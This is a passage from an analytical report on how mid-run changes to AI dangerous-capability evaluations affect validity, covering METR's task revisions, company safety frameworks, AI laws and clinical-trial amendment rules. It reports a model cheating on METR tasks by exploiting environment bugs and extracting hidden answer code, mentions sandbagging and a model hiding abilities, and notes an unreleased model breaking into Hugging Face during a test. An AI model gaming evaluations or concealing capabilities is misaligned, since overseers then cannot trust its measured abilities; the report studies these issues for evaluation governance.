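A result has internal validity if what testers credit for it actually caused it. A mid-run change threatens this when it affects only part of the run or one side of a comparison. If a team rewrites its prompt after task 25, a better score on the second half could come from the new prompt or from easier tasks. Changing the scaffold, the software around a model, carries a similar risk. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with and without scaffolds. One scaffold, which splits a question among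 several calls to the model and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. This drop may not mean that the scaffold makes models less safe, because the splitting step usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so most of the calls were answering a different kind of question. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, though part of that gap may come from the grading, since software graded the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones.

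A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that the threat model is about. Changes to tasks, question format and scoring are the main threats to it. Gringras used an AI judge to identify refusals. Searching for keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. NIST says that tasks and scoring must "resist gaming or subversion by the AI models" under test, which gets harder when a model can write and run code. Because refusals lower scores, the Frontier Model Forum advises checking whether a low score comes from low ability, refusals or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

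### Comparing models across a change

A change can leave a test sound but make its scores for different models no longer comparable. Safety decisions sometimes depend directly on such comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer considers a new model acceptable because it scores consistently lower than an older model the developer has already judged safe.

METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026 and published both sets of results. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it updated or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect.

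| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-4 scored 8.5 minutes on the old tasks but scores 3.6 on the revised ones. If a new model scored 6 minutes on the revised tasks, a developer who compared that with GPT-4's old score would think the new model was weaker and might conclude that it is safe to release. METR's confidence intervals are wide, and the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, so the change doesn't show that the old figures were wrong. But a simple comparison of scores ignores the intervals unless the rule for deciding on release includes them.

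The revision also changed the apparent pace of progress. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different range of difficulty. It calls this a natural consequence of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria, and still considers the new version better overall.

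METR had changed two things, so it needed to find out how much each contributed. It ran several models on both sets of software, first with the old tasks and then with the new ones. It tested three models in all four combinations, which makes this an unusually complete bridging run. The figures are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
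| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, switching only to the new software lowered the estimate, while switching only to the new tasks raised it by more. If METR had run only the final combination, the effect of the tasks would have hidden the effect of the software. The software made almost no difference to o3 on the new tasks, so the two effects don't simply add up. METR also compared the scores task by task and found that, on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

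A bridging run works because it tests the same model under both protocols, so the model's ability can't explain any difference in the score. But it needs enough attempts. With 50 independent attempts under each protocol and a true rate of 25%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of almost 9 points, so the run couldn't reliably detect a real shift of 5 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 600 attempts under each protocol. Using the same tasks under both helps because their difficulty cancels out, but that isn't possible when the tasks are what changed.

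Measuring the effect of a change requires testing more than one model, since the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's, as happened with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some comparisons are no longer possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones.

### What to do when a model cheats

METR (2026) faced a harder scoring problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard rule is to count such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result under two other rules.

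| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs give results that differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on the rule for handling cheating, and each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model.

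The 11.3-hour figure is the most comparable with earlier models' results, because METR scored those models by the same rule. The comparison is still shaky because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, so its score depends more on the scoring rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, mainly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

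A team that chose its rule after seeing these numbers could have supported almost any conclusion. Publishing all three at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the rule. The right rule might also be different in a cyber evaluation, because breaking into the test environment may be good evidence that a model can hack, even though it shows little about whether the model can write ordinary software.

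### Releasing the snapshot that passes

A developer can change which model it tests and keep the rest of the protocol the same. It saves many snapshots during training, and it may run the same tests on each, adjust the training when the results are bad, and release a snapshot that passes. Because this procedure guarantees that the released snapshot has passed, the pass is weaker evidence of safety than a pass on a test that the developer ran once, after training ended.

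A low score from one of several snapshots may be due to luck. If ten snapshots all had a true success rate of 25% and gave independent results, the chance that at least one would solve 9 or fewer of the 50 tasks is about 83%. Snapshots from the same training run are usually very similar, so the real figure would be lower. Training may also lower the score by removing the behaviour the tests look for while leaving the underlying ability in place. For example, a model could learn to refuse the kinds of request in the test set but still answer the same requests in another form.

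In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much of the gain from picking the best-scoring snapshot comes from luck. From each of 75 training runs of small and medium-sized models, mostly on mathematics, they picked the snapshot with the highest accuracy on half of the test items. It beat the final snapshot by 1.33 points on those items, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero. Selecting for low scores instead of high ones should work the same way. The effect is small, but these test sets had hundreds or thousands of items, and luck matters more with 50.

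Picking the top scorer from a larger pool of candidates can lead to a worse choice. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes AI-written programs for finding patterns in DNA that were scored on both a small stand-in test and a fuller benchmark. In one pool, the top scorer on the small test did worse on the benchmark as the pool grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a program that did well on the small test and badly elsewhere. In a second pool, which had no such programs, picking from more candidates helped until the gains levelled off. So the harm depends on whether the pool contains a candidate that passes for the wrong reason, and a developer testing for a dangerous capability doesn't know whether it does.

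The best reply is that good testers invent new attacks as they go, rather than repeating a fixed list of questions until the model passes. They also give less weight to any test that influenced training, and they investigate why a model fails. Testing many snapshots gives them more chances to catch a problem, because a model that hides a dangerous ability would have to hide it at every stage, including early on, when it was presumably worse at hiding things.

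This is a fair answer to the objection that the developer is training to a fixed test. But the developer still stops when its testers run out of successful attacks, so the released model has been selected for surviving those particular testers. The point about early snapshots is stronger, but it helps only if the team counts the worrying results. Suppose one snapshot solves 15 of the 50 tasks and a slightly later one solves 8. The drop is more likely to come from luck or a new habit of refusing than from a lost ability. The team should take the 15 seriously as a lower bound on what the model can do, even if it releases the later snapshot. It could also hold back some tests until it has chosen what to release, so that their results can't influence the choice.

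### Changes that make the result better

Leaving a faulty protocol alone can also produce the wrong answer. Suppose that 5 of the 50 tasks are impossible because a file is missing. A model with a true rate of 25% on the working tasks solves 9 or fewer about 28% of the time, up from 16%. If the team restores the file and reruns those tasks, the chance of this error falls back to 16%. This mid-run change raises the score, but it makes the evaluation more accurate.

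The repair is safe because the reason for it has nothing to do with the score. The file is missing whether the model has solved 7 tasks or 17. The search for faults must also be independent of the score. If a team inspects only the tasks that the model failed, it will find the mistakes that lowered the score and miss those that raised it. The final score will then be too high, even though every correction is right. A team that looks for faults only after an alarming result will end up with a score that is too low, and may wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

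METR checks successful runs for cheating, with several people reviewing flagged runs, and checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. It says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day but usually take at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks or the tasks need fixing. A rule against all mid-run changes would leave those faults in the result.

Replacing a whole test can improve construct validity in the same way. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, then realised that the questions tested factual recall. Gringras added a real sycophancy test in an addendum to the registered plan and kept the original questions as a control. Readers can see what changed and the results from the original questions.

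Khurdi chose a stricter rule for the three models reserved for confirming the main findings. If anyone fixed the test software after one of those models had run, that model would no longer count as reserved. The rule applies whether the repair was honest or convenient, so nobody has to judge motives. It suits a researcher who can bring in another model. A developer with a single release candidate can't do that, but it can rerun the repaired tasks on the candidate and on the older models it is compared with, and report the scores from before and after the repair.

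## Who approves changes today, in company policy and in law?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for changing their safety frameworks, but neither publishes a rule requiring approval for changes to an evaluation already under way. Nothing in the published texts stops the staff who run a test from replacing its tasks or rewriting its scoring before more senior people judge the result. The companies may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders can't check whether they exist or are followed. The new laws on advanced AI also deal mainly with the framework. The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering a mid-run change, because companies that sign it have to keep records of how they tested.

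### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

Under the policy, Anthropic's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal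 risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Nobody in this chain has to approve a change to a protocol. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low, which can draw on whatever evidence turns out to be useful. This makes an amendment hard to define, because a company that hasn't said which tests will be decisive has no fixed plan to amend.

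In 2024, Anthropic considered a stricter arrangement in which its board would approve evaluations beforehand. Version 1.0 of its framework relied on evaluations specified in advance, but version 2.0 dropped them. According to the changelog, Anthropic's most accurate tests change so often that it was more practical to ask for an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold than to seek board approval. This is the only direct discussion in the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks of whether anyone should approve the tests.

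This is a good argument against involving the board, since directors can't meet every time a grading script breaks. Anthropic doesn't discuss approval by someone closer to the work, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer or a colleague who hasn't seen the scores, and the argument is weaker against that option.

The policy is stricter about changes to safeguards than about changes to evaluations. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations, including temporary ones. For evaluations, it must report what it ran on each model and what it found, but not how the tests differed from the plan. If Anthropic switched off an important filter for a week, it should say so in the next Risk Report. But if a team replaced a fifth of the questions in a virology test after the first run, the policy wouldn't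 specifically require Anthropic to mention it, although the company commits in general to being candid about risk.

### What the internal checks would catch

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company commits to investigating promptly, updating the board every quarter and protecting the person who made the report. It must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might break the policy.

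These channels are useful only if there is a rule to break, and no rule covers changes to a test. An employee who thought that colleagues had weakened a test to hide a dangerous ability could still argue that they had broken Anthropic's commitment to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. But the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the policy and approves deployment decisions. Anthropic has partly addressed this conflict by requiring that at least one board member receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

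About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer can check that the Risk Report came out on time and that the right people approved it. But no procedural commitment covers a team changing its scoring after seeing the results, so Anthropic could pass the review even if its teams changed tests often and kept poor records.

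### Five versions in 134 days

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. The company has used this process often. Version 2.0 came almost 13 months after version 1.0, but version 3.4 came only 134 days after version 3.0.

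| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Changes that bear on evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrites the policy and introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
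| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research again |

Three of the four updates after version 3.0 changed a capability threshold. The wording of a threshold can matter a lot. For example, a model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, capabilities that normally grow by a factor of 9 in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, would instead grow by two years' worth, or a factor of 81.

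Version 3.4 settled a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools double the speed of progress compared with a world without them, but progress is no faster than before. This would happen if progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without the tools, and the tools kept it at 9. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress gives little reason to expect that.

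That position is reasonable, but it makes the threshold harder to cross than the alternative reading would. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it.

Anthropic has described the April redefinition in two slightly different ways. On its policy page, it wrote that neither of the main changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the policy's substance. In the changelog, it broadly agreed but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of the versions, so readers can judge for themselves. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers the policy changes since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. Readers have no such record of a change to an evaluation unless the company chooses to mention it.

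Frequent revisions also mean that a threshold's definition can change during an evaluation. A biology evaluation that ran from May 20 to June 5 would have started under one definition of the weapons threshold and finished under another. The policy has no rule for which definition applies. The team could leave every task and score unchanged and still end up testing against a different definition from the one it started with.

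### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fixes more in advance. Before staff run automated tests, called scalable evaluations, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for them, a level of performance suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence.

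OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework also go from the group to the leadership.

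The framework says only that "our team" runs the tests, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without amending the framework. In 2026 there was a dispute over who was running them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied.

The framework does allow one kind of mid-run change, adding tests after seeing the scores. If the automated results leave the advisory group unsure, it can request a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. This is sensible, but its effect depends on when the group requests the deep dive and how it treats the findings.

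In the earlier 50-task example, a single run wrongly clears a model with a true success rate of 25% in 16% of cases. If the group orders a second, equally good test only after an alarming score, and clears the model if the second result is reassuring, the chance of wrongly clearing it rises to 30%. If the group instead orders the second test only after a reassuring score, and doesn't clear the model if the second result is alarming, the chance falls to about 3%, but false alarms become more common. A model with a true rate of 15%, which doesn't need the safeguards, would trigger them 37% of the time instead of 21%.

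OpenAI's framework permits both practices. It doesn't specify how to weigh a deep dive against the earlier scores, and it allows the group to recommend no further action when the automated tests stay below their marks. A group that followed up only when the tests reached their marks would therefore comply with it.

OpenAI already has a stricter procedure for other technical changes. To protect models at its High capability level, the framework requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve every modification to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" before it goes live. More than one person should approve a change to critical infrastructure, and staff must keep records and be able to undo the change. This procedure closely matches the definition of an amendment, but it is one of the framework's security controls, and OpenAI doesn't extend it to evaluations. Someone could argue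 that grading software counts as a "system" and that repairing it would therefore need approval, but that would be much harder to argue for a new prompt or pass mark.

### A framework under revision during an evaluation

In August, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced a new Preparedness Framework, which it appeared not to have published by early December. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1, its announcement linked to the page about the April 2025 update, which suggests that it applied the existing framework.

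OpenAI said in that text that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It didn't promise to do so, and it may have settled the relevant changes internally before publishing them. But the framework also calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Without a published revision, outsiders can't see whether that rule still applied to Astra or what standard replaced it.

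The decision to classify Astra as Critical makes it unlikely that OpenAI was rewriting the framework to avoid an unwelcome result. But the rewrite could still change what the result required the company to do. A rule about changes to evaluations wouldn't cover this, because the tests and scores could stay the same.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations. The document is OpenAI's official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older Preparedness Framework covers disasters with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

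The Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership or any of five named officials can propose an update to this framework, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. Both bodies receive the updates "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

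None of this applies to a change in an evaluation. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI compares scores with preset levels and then makes a "holistic judgment", which can take account of how sound the tests were. If an engineer finds a fault in a test, the advisory group can give the score less weight without anyone repairing the test or recording a change to it.

An error that OpenAI discovers after release is more likely to have formal consequences. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, the company has committed to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". A grading bug that had hidden a dangerous ability could well meet that test. If OpenAI found and fixed the same bug the day before it finished the report, there might be no public record of it.

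### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached its third version in September 2025, has a similar design. The company runs early warning evaluations and sets their alert thresholds low enough to flag a model before it reaches a "critical capability level". Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response, but not the way the team obtained the result. If a change in scoring brought the model back below the threshold, the council might have no response to approve.

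The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 also leave the main decisions to senior people. At Amazon, if a model exceeds a threshold, evaluators report it to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice-president of the team that developed it. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide on deployment, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework.

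xAI put some of its cutoffs into the framework itself. In August 2025, it set a limit for deployment of fewer than one answer for every 20 restricted queries. To relax that limit openly, xAI has to change a published document. This is a simple way to protect one part of a protocol, but a fixed number can't do much if the company remains free to choose different queries. A model that answers 8% of one set may answer 4% of another.

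### Is the flexibility justified?

Anthropic mainly argues that tests specified in advance may miss a new risk or trigger safeguards for a model that is still far from dangerous. Specific methods also go out of date. Version 1.0 of its policy called for using 1% of compute on elicitation, and Anthropic later replaced this and other details with a general requirement to match the effort a real adversary would make.

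Companies also misjudge their own models. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the unreleased model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. People who underestimate a model will probably plan an evaluation that is too easy, and they need to be able to make it harder.

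*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, an outside research centre on AI governance, accepts part of this argument and concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But GovAI points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

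Commitments may never have been as firm as they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that refers to Anthropic as "we", notes that the company could always revise its policy, even though many readers took it as a binding promise. If so, the strength of a commitment depends largely on who can change it and how visibly. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is fairly strong on both counts, but the company has not published an equivalent procedure for changing its evaluations.

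The case for flexibility supports letting teams change tests, but not without a record or a second opinion. Writing down a change takes minutes, and OpenAI already expects engineers to get approval for changes to infrastructure. Routine work could reasonably be exempt from approval, because evaluation teams adjust prompts and repair software constantly, and an approval step for every adjustment would slow them down and might discourage them from fixing things. But that is a poor reason to exempt a new pass mark or a decision to throw out results.

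A harder problem is that both companies judge the evidence as a whole. Suppose a model scores 0.85 on a test with a threshold of 0.80. A company that wants to release the model could raise the threshold to 0.90, which would be an obvious change to the protocol. It could also keep the threshold and decide that the test is a poor guide to real danger. That would have the same effect on the decision, but rules about changing protocols wouldn't cover it. The company will sometimes be right, because some tests are poor guides. To limit this discretion, a company would have to say beforehand how much each test counts and what would justify discounting it. Anthropic has said it can't yet be that specific.

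The people who make this judgment also have an interest in the outcome. At both companies, the chief executive or a delegate has the final say on most releases, and at OpenAI the leadership picks the group that advises it. They may decide in good faith, but they answer for the company's commercial results as well as its safety, and a delay has an immediate cost. Outside assessors could offset this interest, and OpenAI has begun to let several work inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

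### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's deadline comes from this requirement.

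SB 53 applies to whichever document the company designates. For OpenAI, that is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Either company could therefore rewrite its better-known policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as the designated document stayed accurate.

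When a developer releases a new model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require the developer to publish the protocol or list what changed during testing, and it doesn't set a scientific standard for the tests.

SB 53 could still apply indirectly to some mid-run changes, because it requires a developer to follow its own framework, which makes any promise in that framework enforceable. OpenAI writes in its legal framework that it sets performance levels in advance. If staff raised a pass mark after seeing a score, California's attorney general could argue that the company had broken its framework and could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Replacing tasks would be harder to challenge, because OpenAI doesn't promise to keep the same ones.

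The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that ran a test under two scoring rules and published only the reassuring result might violate this provision. A court might not accept either argument. The law's wording also has the awkward side effect of exposing a company that commits to a detailed protocol to more liability than one that promises little about how it will test.

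### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a more demanding bill in June 2025. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep the records until five years after withdrawing the model. If a team changed the tasks halfway through a test, the record would have had to include the changes, because nobody could replicate the test from the original plan.

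New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. A change to an evaluation isn't in itself a safety incident, so the shorter deadline makes little difference to such changes. The amended act will probably apply to mid-run changes only indirectly, in the same ways as SB 53.

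### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta declined to sign.

Like SB 53, the code has rules for changing a framework. A company must record what it changed and why, and give the European Commission's AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. But the code also sets standards for the evaluations themselves, which must have internal validity, external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could achieve.

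These standards limit some changes and encourage others. Rewriting the scoring halfway through and mixing the two sets of results would damage internal validity. But a team that kept using weak prompts because they were in the plan would fall short on elicitation, so the code would sometimes require a mid-run change, which no approval rule would do on its own.

Companies must also keep records of their evaluations, and of the main decisions in their risk assessments, for at least ten years, and give them to the AI Office on request. Those records should normally include any decision to replace a test or discard its results. The Office, unlike the public, could then compare the published conclusion with what the team did. But it would usually do this after the model's release, and the code doesn't require anyone to approve a change before it takes effect.

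### Rules compared

| Framework or law | Who judges the result | Rule for changing the framework | Rule for changing a test mid-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approves; public changelog | None published |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Advisory group recommends; leadership decides | Advisory group can request extra tests; no approval rule for other changes |
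| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | As above | Boards oversee material updates; reasons published within 30 days | None published |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils, once a model reaches an alert threshold | Company updates it periodically | No specific approval step |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Justification published within 30 days of a material change | No approval; developer must follow its own framework |
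| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | Similar to California's | Probably the same as California's |
| EU code of practice | Developer; the AI Office can request records | Changelog; AI Office gets access within five business days | No approval; standards of rigour and record-keeping apply |

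## How do clinical trials control amendments, and does it work?

In a clinical trial, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) usually can't make an important change to the protocol until an outside committee has approved it. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a rule like this for their evaluations. The rule forces sponsors to write changes down and defend them, but it hasn't made changes rare or stopped researchers from leaving them out of the final article.

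The main international standard is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Drug regulators and industry groups agree on common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The United States and the EU add their own binding rules.

### One amendment, from draft to publication

This hypothetical example follows the real steps for amending a trial. Suppose a company is testing a blood pressure drug in a Phase 3 trial, a large late-stage test of whether a drug works, at hospitals in the United States and the EU. Too few patients are joining, so the company wants to raise the age limit from 75 to 80. It also wants to add a kidney test, because older patients are more likely to have weak kidneys.

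The company first drafts the amendment. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires the company to show the old and new wording in track changes and explain the difference.

An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), then reviews the draft. ICH recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medicine. Only members independent of the sponsoring company and of the investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at a hospital, should vote. The company can answer the committee's questions but can't take part in its decision. Committees have a faster procedure for minor changes.

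In the United States, the company also submits the change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can go ahead once it has done so and the IRB has approved the change, in either order, and it doesn't have to wait for the FDA to reply. The FDA says a company that wants comments should ask for them and list its questions.

The EU procedure is slower. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, one country leads the scientific review for all the countries taking part. The lead country has six days to check that the application is complete and 38 days to assess it, and each country then has five days to decide. That makes 49 days, or 80 if the lead country has questions and takes the 31 extra days allowed. If a country misses its deadline, the lead country's conclusion becomes that country's decision. The assessors must be independent of the sponsor and have no financial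 interest in the outcome.

The hospitals then have to adopt the new version. If the change gives patients a reason to reconsider taking part, they may need to consent again, using forms the ethics committee has already approved. Hospitals rarely all switch at the same time, so for a while some patients join under the old protocol and others under the new one.

The change should also be made public. US rules require sponsors to update the ClinicalTrials.gov registry within 30 days of ethics approval if participants must be told about the change, and the registry keeps earlier versions of each entry. An EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, makes the EU's own database public except for confidential material. When the trial ends, the company describes any departures from its planned analysis in a report for regulators, and the researchers should list important changes in their journal article.

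### Which changes need approval

Under ICH guidance, nobody should change or depart from the protocol without prior ethics approval. The exceptions are changes needed to eliminate immediate hazards to participants and, where local law allows, purely logistical or administrative changes.

US law sorts changes more finely. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires sponsors to submit some changes to the FDA beforehand. In Phase 2 and 3 trials, they must submit changes that significantly affect participants' safety, the scope of the study or its scientific quality. In Phase 1 trials, which are small early tests mainly of safety, they must submit only changes that significantly affect safety, and can report other significant changes in their annual report. This gives researchers more freedom while they are still exploring than when the result could support a decision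 to sell the drug.

*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after authorisation, that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the "reliability and robustness" of the data. A sponsor therefore needs approval even for a change that endangers nobody but could distort the result.

| Change | United States | European Union |
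| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher dose in a Phase 3 trial | Submission to the FDA and IRB approval first | Approval first |
| New statistical design in a Phase 1 trial, with no effect on safety | IRB approval first; the FDA can learn of it from the annual report | Approval first, if it is likely to affect the data substantially |
| New lead doctor at a hospital | Notice to the FDA within 30 days | Approval first |
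| Urgent action to protect patients | Act first, then notify the FDA and the IRB | Act first, then notify the countries within seven days |

The FDA imposes no waiting period on amendments and its comments are normally only advice, but it can suspend a trial with an order called a clinical hold. In Phase 2 and 3, one ground for a hold is that the protocol is clearly too poorly designed to meet its stated aims. EU countries can revoke a trial's authorisation, suspend the trial or require the sponsor to change it.

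Investigators must document every deviation and explain the important ones, which are those that could significantly affect the data or participants' rights, safety or well-being. The sponsor sets the criteria for what is important in each trial. Medical usage of "deviation" is a little wider than "unapproved departure", because it can include a one-off exception agreed beforehand, such as enrolling one patient who doesn't meet the entry criteria. This usage appears in the FDA's 2008 inspection manual, as quoted in a letter published by HHS, the US health department.

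The exception for hazards covers only changes that protect patients. If the blood-pressure drug starts causing patients to collapse, doctors can lower the dose immediately. In the EU, a separate article of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* requires them and the sponsor to act when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. But if the company discovers that its questionnaire is producing useless data, it must get approval before rewriting it.

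In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the EU's procedure. The proposal, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026), would keep the two tests for a substantial modification. It would add a category of "parallel" modifications, which a sponsor could submit while an earlier one is under review. This suggests that sponsors often want to make another change before they have a decision on the last one.

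### Keeping results from the people who make changes

Ethics committees can't easily tell whether a sponsor proposed a change to make the drug look better, so trials also try to hide the results from anyone who could change the protocol. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor's staff who run the trial shouldn't know either.

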